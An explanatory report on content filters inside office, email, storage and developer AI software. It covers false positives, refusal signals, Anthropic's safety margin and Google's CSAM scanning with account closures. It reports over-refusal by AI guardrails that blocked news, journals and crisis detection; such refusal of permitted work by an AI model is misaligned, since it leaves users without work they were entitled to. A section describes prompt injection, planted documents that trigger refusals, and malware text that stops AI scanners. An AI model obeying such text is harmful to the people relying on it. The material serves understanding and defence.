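# Content policies inside storage, email, search and office software

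## What does it mean for an AI content policy to govern a basic utility?

Companies that make AI assistants write rules about what the assistants may say or help with, and enforce those rules with automated filters. Similar filters now run inside word processors, email, cloud storage, search and coding tools, where they act on the user's own material. In November 2024 an iPhone owner selected a two-page document in Apple's Notes app and asked Writing Tools, Apple's built-in editing software, for a "friendly" version. The software returned only a message that it was not designed for that type of content. The document was a story about the writer's first relationship, in the last year of high school. The writer reported in a support-forum thread, *writing tools aren't designed to work with this type of content* (2024), that the rewrite worked after they changed four or five "red flag words".

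The episode was minor, and 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* (2026) reports that Apple has since replaced the tool with one that takes requests in ordinary language. But nobody involved did anything unusual. The writer wanted to change the tone of their own text.

A *content policy* is a company's written rules on what its software may store, process or produce. A *basic utility* is general-purpose software that people expect to work whatever the content, such as a text editor, email service, search engine or cloud folder. A content policy governs a utility when the result of an ordinary operation, like saving, sending, finding or correcting something, depends on whether the company prohibits that kind of material.

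People can reasonably disagree about which software meets that definition. Notes kept storing and displaying the story throughout, and only the AI rewriting stopped, so one could say that the utility worked and an optional extra did not. But OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, leans toward seeing AI as a whole as a utility. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it expects AI to become "analogous to basic internet infrastructure", and gives this as its reason for imposing rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it believes they are necessary.

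In this report, the *supplier* runs the model or service, the *customer* is the organisation that buys it, and the *user* is the person who works with it. A *filter* is any automated check that can block, alter or report content under a content policy. Some filters are *classifiers*, smaller AI models that score content for a forbidden category and trigger an action above a set score. Others use *hash matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. A *false positive* occurs when a filter flags legitimate content. *Recourse* means the ways an affected person can get a filter's decision explained, reviewed or reversed.

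### How a policy reaches a utility

Some services were scanning what people store or send long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Email providers were filtering spam in the 1990s, and in 2009 Microsoft developed PhotoDNA, which matches images against known pictures of child sexual abuse. Many of the documented cases of closed accounts and missing messages come from these older systems, so it would be a mistake to blame them all on the policies of AI assistants.

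A case involving an older system is evidence about AI assistant policies only where the mechanism is the same. Hash matching involves no judgement about meaning, so a mistaken match doesn't show how a classifier will treat a short story with a sexual theme. A classifier that scores previously unseen photographs is more comparable, since it can miss context much as a text classifier can. Spam filtering also differs because the recipient usually wants the filter. When an older system and a new one do share something, it is often how decisions are handled afterwards, such as whether anyone tells the user and whether a person reviews the complaint.

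Other utilities contain a language model, which comes with rules that the supplier wrote for a chat assistant. Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft Word, has filters that block offensive language in prompts and, in Microsoft's words, "avoid synthesizing suggestions in sensitive contexts". Copilot Chat, part of the same office software, filters sexual material, violence, hate speech, self-harm and "fairness concerns" by default. Few people need a chat assistant to invent violent material, but a lawyer may need it to summarise violent witness statements. Microsoft now lets users turn off the default filters for legal review, investigations, law enforcement and content moderation, so that they can summarise or analyse material "that was previously blocked". An administrator must enable this for a chosen group, and each member must turn the filter off separately for each conversation. Microsoft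 says the safeguards for copyright, biosecurity and images stay on for everyone.

Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, applies its chat rules to office software more directly. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes the checks on two models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and the rules on switching models apply equally to the web chat and to Claude for Microsoft 365. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, connected services and search results, so text the user never typed can set them off. This happens far more easily in a program full of other people's documents than in an empty chat window.

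Content policies can also reach users through products built on another company's model. Apple's Foundation Models framework lets independent developers use Apple's language model in their apps, and the model comes with filters that Apple calls guardrails. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum begun during the test releases of iOS 26, one developer found that the guardrails rejected mainstream political news in a news-reading app. Another reported failures on more than half of the prompts in a camping app, including prompts about purifying water. A third found that the model would not give the capital of France, though it would give the capital of Gondor, a country in Tolkien's fiction. A later test release fixed that fault. These complaints concern unfinished software and come from people with a reason to complain, so they don't give an overall error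 rate. But Apple's staff accepted the substance of the complaints, apologised and said they were working to reduce false positives.

According to BGR's *All Apple Intelligence Features Coming In iOS 27*, custom versions of Google's Gemini models power Apple's newer AI features. What an iPhone will do with a paragraph may therefore depend on choices made by both Apple and Google.

### What happens when a filter acts

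The mildest outcome is a refusal with notice, in which the software declines and displays a message. These notices vary in force. On the MacRumors forum in early 2026, a member called woolypants complained of getting Apple's message about 90 per cent of the time. Another member replied that it was only a warning and that pressing "Continue" still produced the rewrite. A notice may also give no reason. The author of the high-school story had to guess which words had triggered the notice.

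A *silent block* happens when a filter acts and nobody tells the affected user. For example, a mail service might discard a message before delivery without telling either party. The sender believes it arrived and the recipient does not know it existed, so neither knows to complain.

*Partial omission* is even harder to notice, because the software still produces a result. It leaves out the flagged material and the rest looks normal, as when a summary of ten customer complaints covers only eight. An omission need not mislead anyone if the reader is told about it. Organisations can set data-protection rules, which are separate from a supplier's content policy, that stop Copilot from summarising certain files. According to Microsoft, Copilot can still link to those files, so the reader knows they exist. Under Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to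 behave, Claude may similarly keep its reasons for declining part of a task to itself but "should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*).

With a *fallback*, a less capable model answers the flagged request. For example, when one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request to Opus 5.5 about virology or toxicology, the older Opus 5 answers it in the same conversation. Certain cybersecurity requests go to an even older model, and Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning without offering a fallback. Anthropic shows a notice and labels the answer with the model's name. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the same check again. Users can turn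 the feature off, in which case the conversation pauses when a request is flagged.

An unannounced fallback would look to the user like an ordinary poor answer. Something close to this happened with Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, whose safeguards weakened some answers about building advanced AI models without notice. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible.

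The last outcome is action against the whole account, whereas the other four affect a message, a file or an answer. If the supplier suspends the account over one flagged item, the user can lose the mail, photographs and documents behind the same login, along with access to any other service that sends password resets to the account's email address.

### Working on a text and writing a new one

Much of what people ask of a utility is a *transformation task*, meaning work on text they already have, such as proofreading, summarising or translating. In *What about my school paper is Writing Tools not designed to work* (2025), a student wanted corrections to grammar and sentence structure, and Apple's software stopped at one non-explicit paragraph about a past romance. Writing new text is different because the model supplies content the user did not have.

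In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) instructs its assistant to comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode, format or correct text that the user has supplied, even if the output would ordinarily break the rules on restricted or sensitive content. For example, the assistant should refuse a request for a mayor's personal phone number. But if a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the assistant should produce it, even though it will contain private phone numbers.

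The argument for the exception is that it adds little risk. A person who already has a text gains very little ability to do harm from a translated or tidier copy, and many other tools can check spelling, change formats and translate without advanced AI. Refusing these tasks also gets in the way of legitimate work such as content moderation.

OpenAI also limits the exception to material from the user's own input. The assistant must not fill in missing parts, fetch a forbidden text when given only its link or title, or clarify or correct instructions for harmful acts. The exception covers information, not actions, and a good cause does not broaden it.

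The ban on correcting harmful instructions makes the distinction harder to maintain. Improving grammar is permitted, but good proofreading removes ambiguity, which makes weapon-making instructions more useful. Ownership is also a problem. A stolen customer database is "user-provided" too, and OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users have the right to what they upload, leaving abuse to separate measures such as blocking specific requests and monitoring for unusual activity. The case for exempting transformation is therefore strong for most texts but weaker for a small class of them, and a supplier that wants to catch that class will need some check on what users bring in.

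A published exemption also does not guarantee that a product will allow the exempted use. OpenAI says its Model Spec describes the model and not the entire product, and the product has other layers of enforcement. Apple's framework, for example, offers developers a looser guardrail setting for transforming content, which Apple staff recommended for news summaries. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* reports that this setting stopped an app that answers questions about snooker from being blocked over the name of the player Judd Trump, but only for plain text. The block returned when the app asked for structured output (data in fixed fields), which it needs to draw its player cards. According to a post listed on Apple's *Foundation Models* forum page, Apple's cloud model lacked the setting and would not extract names, years, depths and coordinates from web pages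 about sunken warships.

### Why the same rule costs more in a utility

A refusal in a chat window usually deprives the user of one answer, and the user can rephrase the question. Rephrasing works less well when the content is the user's own. A user can't rephrase Judd Trump's name, for example. One developer in the guardrails thread tested an app on entries from a personal journal, and an account of a violent crime against a friend triggered the filter. Getting past the filter would have required making the journal less accurate.

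Other software may also depend on the result, and a program, unlike a person reading a refusal, needs instructions to recognize that something went wrong. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that developers who build on Claude receive a refusal as a normal response with a marker in it, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss it. The makers of one sec, an app that helps people cut down on social media, describe a worse problem in *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*. They ask Apple's model to judge whether a user seems to be in deep distress, so that the app can display a banner with crisis support. They report that the guardrails, which are meant to protect people, often block the model's reply in these conversations, so the app cannot tell that it should show the banner and some users miss the offer of help.

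Dependence also means that a supplier can break a working product by adjusting a filter or a model. One developer with an app on sale wrote in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* that requests which had worked a couple of weeks earlier were now failing. In a post headed *Foundation Models*, the developer of a health app that summarises users' own glucose and menstrual-cycle data reported that every prompt failed on the second test release of iOS 27 after months of reliable service. The looser guardrail setting did not help, because the request passed the guardrail but the model refused it.

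How much this matters depends on whether the user can switch to another service. An editing feature is easy to replace, and one member of the MacRumors thread had moved to other writing software. OpenAI's point that many tools can do the same transformations applies here too, so a refusal inconveniences the user less but is also less useful as a safeguard. The health app's developer has fewer options, because sending the prompts to another company's model would mean that users' medical data left their phones. Employees cannot enable Microsoft's exemption themselves if their administrator has not done so. Email addresses and photo archives are the hardest to replace, because banks, employers and doctors write to the address, and no other service can restore what the closed account held.

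## How does a filter work inside these programs?

When an office worker clicks a button to summarise a long email thread, the email program collects text, sends it to a language model and displays the reply. The worker sees these steps as a single operation, but a filter can act at each one.

### The path of one request

The program first assembles a *prompt*, the text it sends to the model. The worker's only input is the click, and the program adds its own instructions about length and format, then the thread, which may contain thousands of words by a dozen people. Some programs copy the whole thread into the prompt. Others use an *agent*, a model that can operate tools, which searches for the messages with a mail-search tool and reads the results.

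On Azure, the cloud service through which other companies build on AI models, Microsoft offers checks at four points. One check covers the prompt and another covers the finished answer. If the program uses an agent, two more can cover what the agent is about to send to a tool and what the tool returns. These two are still in preview and run only if the customer has configured them.

Programs therefore check the thread differently depending on how the developer built them. Microsoft gives the example of a customer who filters a model for violence, then builds an agent on it with its own filter that covers only prompts and final answers. The agent's settings completely replace the model's, so nothing scans the fetched material for violence. One program could stop at the first check on a thread about an assault at work, while another passes the same messages to the same model unscanned.

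Next, the model processes the thread. Suppliers train their models to decline some requests, so the model may refuse even though no filter has acted. If it writes a summary, the last filter checks it. The summary might fail even though the thread passed, because it could gather scattered references to violence into three sentences.

Many programs display an answer while the model is still writing it. In that case, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure sends the text in segments until the model finishes or the filter detects content it must block. The worker could see four points of the summary before the text stops. If the program waits for the complete answer, Azure normally returns nothing from a blocked one, though it occasionally returns part of a longer answer.

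The filter can also fail. If it is down or takes too long, Azure completes the request without filtering and adds an error note to the response. This is arguably the right default for a utility, since a fault in the filter doesn't stop anyone's work. But it means the same thread could get a summary one day and a refusal the next, even if neither the thread nor the policy has changed.

### What each kind of filter can recognise

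The simplest filter checks text against a list of banned terms. Such lists are still in use. Google's *Vertex AI V1 API* includes a code for content blocked over terms on a "terminology blocklist", and Microsoft lists blocklists among Azure's default safety features. A word list is fast and predictable, and it can show which term triggered it. But it ignores context, so it treats an insult quoted in a harassment complaint the same as the original insult. It also misses misspelled terms.

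A user who gets a text past a filter by rewording it learns little about the kind of filter involved. The iPhone owner who changed a few words to get a story through Apple's software could have met either a word list or a classifier, because changing words also changes the score a classifier gives to the whole text.

Hash matching recognises only copies of items already in a database, so it misses a new photograph however clearly it breaks the rules. An exact fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file at all, so systems such as PhotoDNA use fingerprints that survive resizing and small edits. In the email example, hash matching could flag a known forbidden image attached to the thread but would do nothing about the text. Azure has a similar check for text, which looks for known song lyrics, articles and recipes in the model's answers, though Microsoft builds it as a classifier.

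Classifiers can handle material nobody has seen before. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised one. Staff rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training examples from those rules, retrained the classifier and tested whether it still caught dangerous requests. (Anthropic calls these rules the classifier's "constitution", but they are separate from the constitution that describes Claude's behaviour.)

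A classifier can't determine the purpose of a request from its text alone. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and in writing that looks much like work on a poison. A person with bad intentions can also describe a dangerous task as ordinary research. Suppliers can use information from outside the text, and Anthropic is working on using "account trust signals" for Opus 5 and 5.5, which would mean that two people could get different results from the same words.

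A filter's accuracy can also depend on the language. Microsoft trained and tested Azure's four main text classifiers on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that accuracy and false positives may vary in other languages. A company that works in Polish or Indonesian would have to run its own tests.

Unlike the separate checks, trained refusal is part of the model itself. The model can read the whole thread, so in principle it is best placed to tell a police report from a threat. But customers can't set a threshold for trained refusal. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters as a barrier that does not directly influence how the model behaves, so loosening them doesn't change what the model is trained to refuse. The developer of the glucose and menstrual-cycle app had this problem with Apple's looser guardrail setting.

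Because each method has gaps, suppliers combine them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes combining trained refusal, classifiers and later analysis of patterns of misuse, on the view that no single layer is a perfect defence. But each added layer can also block a worker's request to summarise a harmless thread.

### One filter's categories and levels

Azure's filter sorts harmful text into four categories and grades each passage as safe, low, medium or high. The table condenses Microsoft's definitions.

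| Category | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and fairness | Stereotypes and prejudiced opinions; slurs quoted in research or dictionaries | Insults and bullying; denial of the Holocaust or of slavery | Calls for violence against a group; recruitment to extremism |
| Sexual | Sex scenes in fiction; medical diagnoses; personal accounts of trauma | Explicit descriptions of sexual activity; advertisements for sex toys | Child sexual abuse; rape; solicitation of commercial sex |
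| Violence | Violent scenes in fiction; personal experiences of violence | Graphic descriptions; threats; neutral references to genocide or known mass shootings | Terrorist propaganda; plans for attacks |
| Self-harm | Suicide in fiction; personal experiences, including seeking professional help | Wishes, fantasies or personal experiences of suicide; encouragement of self-harm | Methods of suicide; instructions for writing a goodbye message |

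The customer sets a threshold for each category, and the filter blocks whatever reaches it. By default, Microsoft sets the threshold at medium for all four categories, on both prompts and answers. At that setting, the filter should usually allow fiction and accounts of being attacked but block a graphic threat. Only customers Microsoft has approved may turn detection off entirely.

Some ordinary office text falls on the wrong side of that line, or on both sides. Microsoft counts historical references to the Holocaust as medium violence even when they neither endorse nor glorify it, but its definition of "safe" covers violence-related terms in education and history. A thread in which teachers plan a lesson on the Holocaust fits both descriptions. Personal experiences of self-harm likewise appear under both low and medium, so a message telling a colleague about a past suicide attempt could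 be allowed or blocked at the default setting. These definitions show where the filter is likely to be inconsistent, but not how often it is.

An administrator who trusted Microsoft's labels when trying to loosen the filter would tighten it instead. Microsoft calls the low setting "least restrictive" and the high setting "most restrictive", but the behaviour it lists beside them is that low flags everything from low severity upwards and high flags only the worst material.

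Google's service for developers instead gives each category two scores, one for how likely the text is to be harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, a prompt asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark, and the model is instructed to be as mean as possible. The sample answer scores about 0.72 out of 1 for the probability of harassment and 0.31 for severity, and the filter blocks it at its strictest setting. A filter that used severity alone might have been more lenient.

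The defaults also differ. Google leaves these adjustable filters off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, though its filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information stay on. An email program built on Azure could therefore handle a thread differently from one built on Google, even if neither developer has made any decision about content. These defaults apply to what outside developers build, and Microsoft and Google can choose other settings for Copilot and Gmail.

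### The safety margin

Every classifier with a threshold flags some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other. In an invented example, ten of 100,000 requests are harmful. At one threshold, the classifier flags 100 requests, including eight of the harmful ones. At a lower threshold, it flags 1,000, including nine. The lower threshold catches one more harmful request but also flags 899 more harmless ones. Whenever harmful requests are rare, most of what a cautious filter stops will tend to be harmless.

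Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the *safety margin*. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch. It expected the false positives to frustrate people, but thought this was acceptable in order to make the rest of the model's abilities widely available.

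The margin also limits the damage when someone gets past the classifier. Most *jailbreaks*, techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, are narrow. If the classifier blocks much more than the dangerous requests, a narrow jailbreak gives access only to material in the margin. Anthropic classified the jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 as minor in this sense.

One of those bypasses led to a stricter filter. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government placed export controls on the model after learning of it. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and said that the classifier would flag more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. The extra protection was small by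 Anthropic's own account, and the added false alarms affected programmers who had no part in the dispute. The company's best defence is probably that it could not have restored access to the model as quickly without the new classifier.

The margin was wider still in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* used the question "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the filters were in the first days. In August a revised classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's own testing, while still generally catching dangerous and dual-use research. It did so by better separating harmless questions from risky ones, which shows that a supplier can sometimes reduce false positives without simply accepting more risk.

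Anthropic's argument for starting with a broad filter was that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The argument is strong for a model with dangerous abilities but weaker for the email summary, which needs none of those abilities and which an older model could write. The fallback to an older model is in effect a concession to this point. It keeps the filter broad for the strongest model while still giving an answer to most of the harmless requests the filter catches.

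### Text the user never typed

Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, that includes memory, meaning what Claude has kept from earlier conversations. The worker in the example typed nothing, so a filter that checked only the worker's own words would have had nothing to check.

If the filter checked only typed requests, anyone could put a forbidden request in a file and ask the model to read it. Fetched text can also contain *prompt injection*, instructions that someone has hidden in an email, document or web page to take control of the model. To catch these, Microsoft offers a check on documents, emails and web pages that runs on both the prompt and what tools return. Google has measures against such attacks at each stage of a request to Gemini in its office software, and warns that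 Gemini in Gmail may not summarise a set of messages if one of them contains malicious content.

When a filter scans fetched text, any participant in a shared thread can accidentally cause a refusal. Anthropic advises users to edit their previous message before retrying, but that doesn't help when the text that triggered the refusal is in a colleague's email, which the worker can't edit.

An outsider who can add text to a shared folder, mailbox or website that an assistant reads could also deliberately plant material there to make the assistant stop working for other people. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that one planted document can stop an assistant that answers questions from a document collection from answering a chosen question, without affecting others. The attack counts as successful if the assistant fails to answer for any reason, so not every success involves a safety filter.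 *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes how an attacker can exploit filters' false positives to deny service to users. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) shows that planted text in retrieved documents can make a model's safeguards refuse ordinary questions.

An attacker can also plant content that keeps the filter busy. *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that this could slow the system by a factor of up to 148. The researchers tested complete agent systems that worked on the web, on a desktop, on code and in teams of agents. Where several agents shared one filter, the delay spread to all of them, and the straightforward defences they tried did not adequately solve the problem.

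These experiments were run by people trying to break the systems, so they don't show how often offices are attacked this way. Attackers have, however, tried something similar on security software. The security company ESET and the security writer Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, each describe malware containing text meant to make an AI scanner stop examining it. ESET advises that no single model should have sole authority to declare code safe, and that a missing answer should trigger further checks. The same advice would help an office that uses an assistant to sort complaints or invoices, where a person should handle any message the assistant can't process.

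### What the calling program receives

When a filter stops the summary, the email program receives the notice before the worker does. Programs on the internet report the outcome of a request with a number, such as 200 for success or 400 for a problem with the request. The number a filter produces depends on the supplier.

When Anthropic refuses a request, it returns HTTP status 200, the code for success. The response has no text, but it includes a "stop_reason" field with the value "refusal" and usually a category: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, or general harms. An email program that ignores "stop_reason" will show the worker a blank panel. In bulk jobs, Anthropic lists refused requests among the successful results, so a company that summarises 5,000 threads overnight could find no errors in the log and still be missing some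 summaries.

The other large suppliers use different signals for the same events.

| Supplier | Signal for a blocked prompt | Signal for a blocked or interrupted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 200, with stop reason "refusal" and no text | 200, with stop reason "refusal", possibly after some text |
| Microsoft (Azure) | 400, with error code "content_filter" | 200, with finish reason "content_filter" |
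| Google | A "blockReason" in the prompt feedback | A finish reason such as "SAFETY" or "PROHIBITED_CONTENT", with the text removed |
| OpenAI | An error code such as "bio_policy" | An incomplete response with the reason "content_filter" |

According to a reply in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Google returns status 200 for a blocked request. A program written for Azure and moved to Google or Anthropic would therefore no longer get an error when a prompt is blocked.

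An interrupted answer is easier to mishandle than an empty one because it looks like a finished one. Anthropic tells developers to treat any partial text as incomplete and discard it. If the email program keeps the partial text, the worker gets a summary of only the first half of the thread, with no indication that the rest is missing.

Resending the request to the same model or continuing the conversation usually produces another refusal. Anthropic advises developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the filter, or to clear the history. In the email example, that turn contains other people's messages. A program that drops the offending message and tries again will get a summary, but the worker may not know the summary is incomplete unless the program shows what it left out.

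The alternative is a fallback to a weaker model, which happens automatically in Claude's own apps but which outside developers have to configure. If the filter interrupts an answer that the program is displaying as it arrives, Anthropic lets the weaker model continue from the text already written, so one summary can be written by two models. The response marks where the second model took over and names it, but the worker sees this only if the developer chose to display it. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation that allow a fallback can go directly to the weaker model. If that model is overloaded, the program gets the original refusal.

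Anthropic also charges customers for a blocked request that produced no text if the category is biology, AI development or extraction of reasoning, because it measures few false positives in those categories. It doesn't charge if the category is cybersecurity or general harms, presumably because it is less sure there that the filter was right.

A refusal by the model itself is the hardest for software to detect. Anthropic returns it as ordinary text. Google does the same for its image models, with the finish reason "STOP", which it also uses for successful answers. The email program would then display the refusal in the summary panel, or save it in a database as if it were the summary. OpenAI makes detection somewhat easier by returning refusals as a separate type of output, which a program can check for.

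Even a program that handles every signal correctly may have little information to show the user. Google's list of reasons includes "OTHER" and "unspecified", and Anthropic's category can be empty. In *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes a research job on Azure that searched and fetched files, then ended as incomplete because of the content filter. The developer believed nothing in the files could have triggered it, and other inputs worked. The response gave no details of the trigger, so the developer asked whether they could log the intermediate results for clues.

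## What happens when cloud storage is scanned for forbidden content?

Companies scan cloud storage mainly for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and they search private files as well as shared ones. These filters act on the stored files themselves, whereas a filter that blocks the summary of an email thread leaves the thread in the mailbox. One match can lead to a report to the authorities and the loss of the whole account.

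Google is a useful example because it publishes its process and its figures, and several people whose accounts it closed have described what happened. Other companies claim similar powers. According to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, Microsoft does a "limited review" of files uploaded to its OneDrive service, and Dropbox says it can disable accounts that store illegal content.

### From an upload to a report

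One of the two ways Google searches accounts is hash matching, which uses digital fingerprints to find copies of images already identified as abuse. Google gets the fingerprints from organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image at least three times before they add its fingerprint to the list they share with companies. Google then checks each fingerprint again, according to the company's own account, *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022). At that time, about 90 per cent of the images Google reported matched known material.

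Classifiers look for new images that resemble confirmed abuse. Jasper wrote that Google designed them to recognise harmless pictures, such as a child playing in the bath, and that a trained specialist looks at every new image before Google reports it. For copies of known images, Google now describes quality checks on the process but doesn't promise that a person will look at each match.

When Google identifies an image as CSAM, it removes the image and reports it to NCMEC. The report can include the file, information that identifies the user or the child, and other context. If Google suspects that the user is abusing a child, producing such images or trafficking, it sends a second report to help NCMEC set priorities. NCMEC passes reports to police around the world. Investigators who want more data from Google have to use a legal process.

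Google may also review the rest of the account, including nearby files and how the person uses the account. It can then show a warning, restrict some services or disable the account. It tells users when it disables an account, and they can appeal twice.

Reporting a user and closing their account are separate decisions. Google closes accounts for breaking its own rules, so an account can stay closed even after police investigate and find that its owner committed no crime.

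Google's rules also prohibit "obscene visual representations of children", including cartoons, as well as grooming (befriending a child to abuse them) and blackmail with intimate images.

### How many reports and closures

Google sent NCMEC about 53,000 reports in the 30 days before 10 August 2026, according to *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026). About 11 per cent of them contained at least one file that Google had tagged as probably AI-generated. Automated detection found 99.57 per cent of the content Google reported in the second half of 2025, though this figure doesn't measure how accurate the detection was.

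The number of people who lose their accounts is harder to find. Jasper wrote that Google suspended about 270,000 accounts and made more than a million reports in the first half of 2022. A later edition of Google's transparency report, online in 2025, listed 599,046 reports and 360,375 accounts "enforced". The account figure includes restrictions on individual services as well as disabled accounts, so it can't be compared with the 2022 suspensions.

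At the August 2026 rate, Google would make about 320,000 reports in half a year, less than a third of the 2022 figure. This doesn't necessarily mean Google is finding less abuse, because one report can contain many files and Google can send several reports about the same person.

### Accounts that Google closed

In August 2022 the New York Times reported that a father, identified only as Mark, had taken photographs of his young son's groin for a doctor. Google flagged the photographs as abuse and closed his account. The photographs were new, so no database could have held their fingerprints, and a classifier probably flagged them. Google's human reviewers should have caught the mistake but didn't. They were not medical experts and did not consult any about each case, according to the Guardian's *Google refuses to reinstate man's account after he took medical images* (2022).

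The New York Times also reported a similar case in Texas (SiliconANGLE, 2022). Investigators cleared both fathers, but according to PiunikaWeb, neither got his account back. In October 2022, Google said it would let people who appeal submit documents from independent professionals and the police. Both fathers had this kind of evidence.

More context would help reviewers, but Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, told the Guardian that proper context requires further access to a user's data. A company could make fewer mistakes about medical photographs by reading users' emails to their doctors, for example, but that would intrude further on their privacy.

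Mark Russo's case is different because the filter flagged his files correctly. Russo, an independent developer, was building an app that detects nude images on a phone without sending them anywhere. To test it, he unpacked NudeNet, a public research dataset of more than 700,000 images, into his Google Drive. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, published in December 2025, reported that he lost access to his account on 31 July. He appealed the same day and explained where the images came from. Google rejected that appeal and a second one.

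Russo also alerted the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which found more than 120 images of identified or known victims in the dataset. The site that hosted the dataset removed it after the centre contacted it. More than 250 academic works had cited or used NudeNet. By Russo's count, about 700 of the images were a problem, and Google deleted more than 130,000 of his files.

Google restored the account after 404 Media asked about it. A spokesperson said that the review "should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious". Google accepted that it had misjudged Russo's intent, but not that it had misidentified the images, so a more accurate classifier would not have prevented the mistake. A reviewer needed to consider why somebody would have a few illegal images among hundreds of thousands of others, which Russo had already explained in his appeal.

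Masahiro Itosugi, a Japanese manga artist whose early work was adult manga, may have disagreed with Google about the rule itself. In a post on 16 May 2026, Itosugi described uploading older works to Google Drive, receiving a warning, appealing, and then losing the account (Iikura-Gross, 2026, *Aki Sora Manga's Masahiro Itosugi Reports Being Banned by Google*). Iikura-Gross does not name the work that set off the warning or say whether a person reviewed it, and the article has no comment from Google.

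National standards differ most on drawings of this kind. In 2011 Tokyo's government listed one of Itosugi's series, *Aki Sora*, among the first titles it considered restricting as harmful to young people, and two volumes went out of print. The restrictions did not cover digital editions, which remained available. If Google's filter flagged a work like that, the artist could lawfully publish it online in Japan but couldn't keep a copy in Drive. Itosugi agreed with a commenter that Google applies "Western standards", and added that users can't choose the standards of their own region.

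Less well-documented complaints appear regularly on Reddit, and PiunikaWeb collected several. One user reported losing a Google account after backing up old WhatsApp pictures, including photographs from a baptism and a swimming pool, and said that Google rejected the appeal within ten minutes. These complaints come from the users themselves, and nobody outside Google can check what its filter found.

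### Why one file can close so much

Users can lose their accounts over files they never chose to upload. Google Photos can copy pictures from a phone to online storage automatically, so the filter can scan a photograph that a parent took for a doctor.

Losing a Google account can also lock people out of their accounts at other companies. Password resets go to the lost email address, and many websites let people sign in through Google instead of with a password. Banks often text customers a one-time code for security, but Mark's mobile phone service was also from Google, so when he lost his number, he could no longer receive the codes his other accounts needed.

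People who work through their account can also lose income. Russo lost a Gmail account he had used for 14 years, the Google service his apps relied on, and the one that paid him for advertising. One of the Reddit users, a freelancer who had backed up 6,000 photographs of a niece and nephews, reported losing access to two freelance marketplaces, a payment service, a website and home security cameras. Google restored that account within 24 hours of a second appeal.

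Google has reasons to act against the account and not just the file. Someone who trades abuse images can easily replace a deleted one, and closing the account stops them from sharing more through it. Letting suspended users download their archive is also risky, because Google might hand back illegal files it has not found.

But closing an account doesn't help the police, who have already received the report, or a child in danger. Google could stop a suspected user from uploading and sharing while still letting them receive email and confirm their identity to other services. It already says it can restrict particular services and aims to act proportionately. The worst consequences for Mark and Russo came from losing email, logins and a phone number, none of which Google needed to take away to stop them sharing pictures.

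### What scanning achieves

The strongest argument for scanning is that it finds children whom nobody was looking for. In one of Google's examples, a report contained images of primary-school children in a classroom, some of them new to Google, and the account holder appeared to have made them. Police identified two children and protected them from further harm. In another, one previously identified image led police to a person abusing children in their care, and three children were rescued. Cases like this are a reason a company might treat even one file as serious.

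Brooks reported that Google now translates some reports for police forces that don't work in English. In Thailand, 43 translated reports helped identify 47 victims in the first part of 2026. Google chose these examples, so they show what a report can do but not how often reports succeed.

Scanning also protects victims long after the abuse. NCMEC describes images of one child that have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files it receives. No person could find and remove that many copies by hand, and the child, now presumably an adult, can't reasonably be expected to ask each company to do it. Hash matching is good at finding such copies, and it doesn't require anyone to look at new family photographs.

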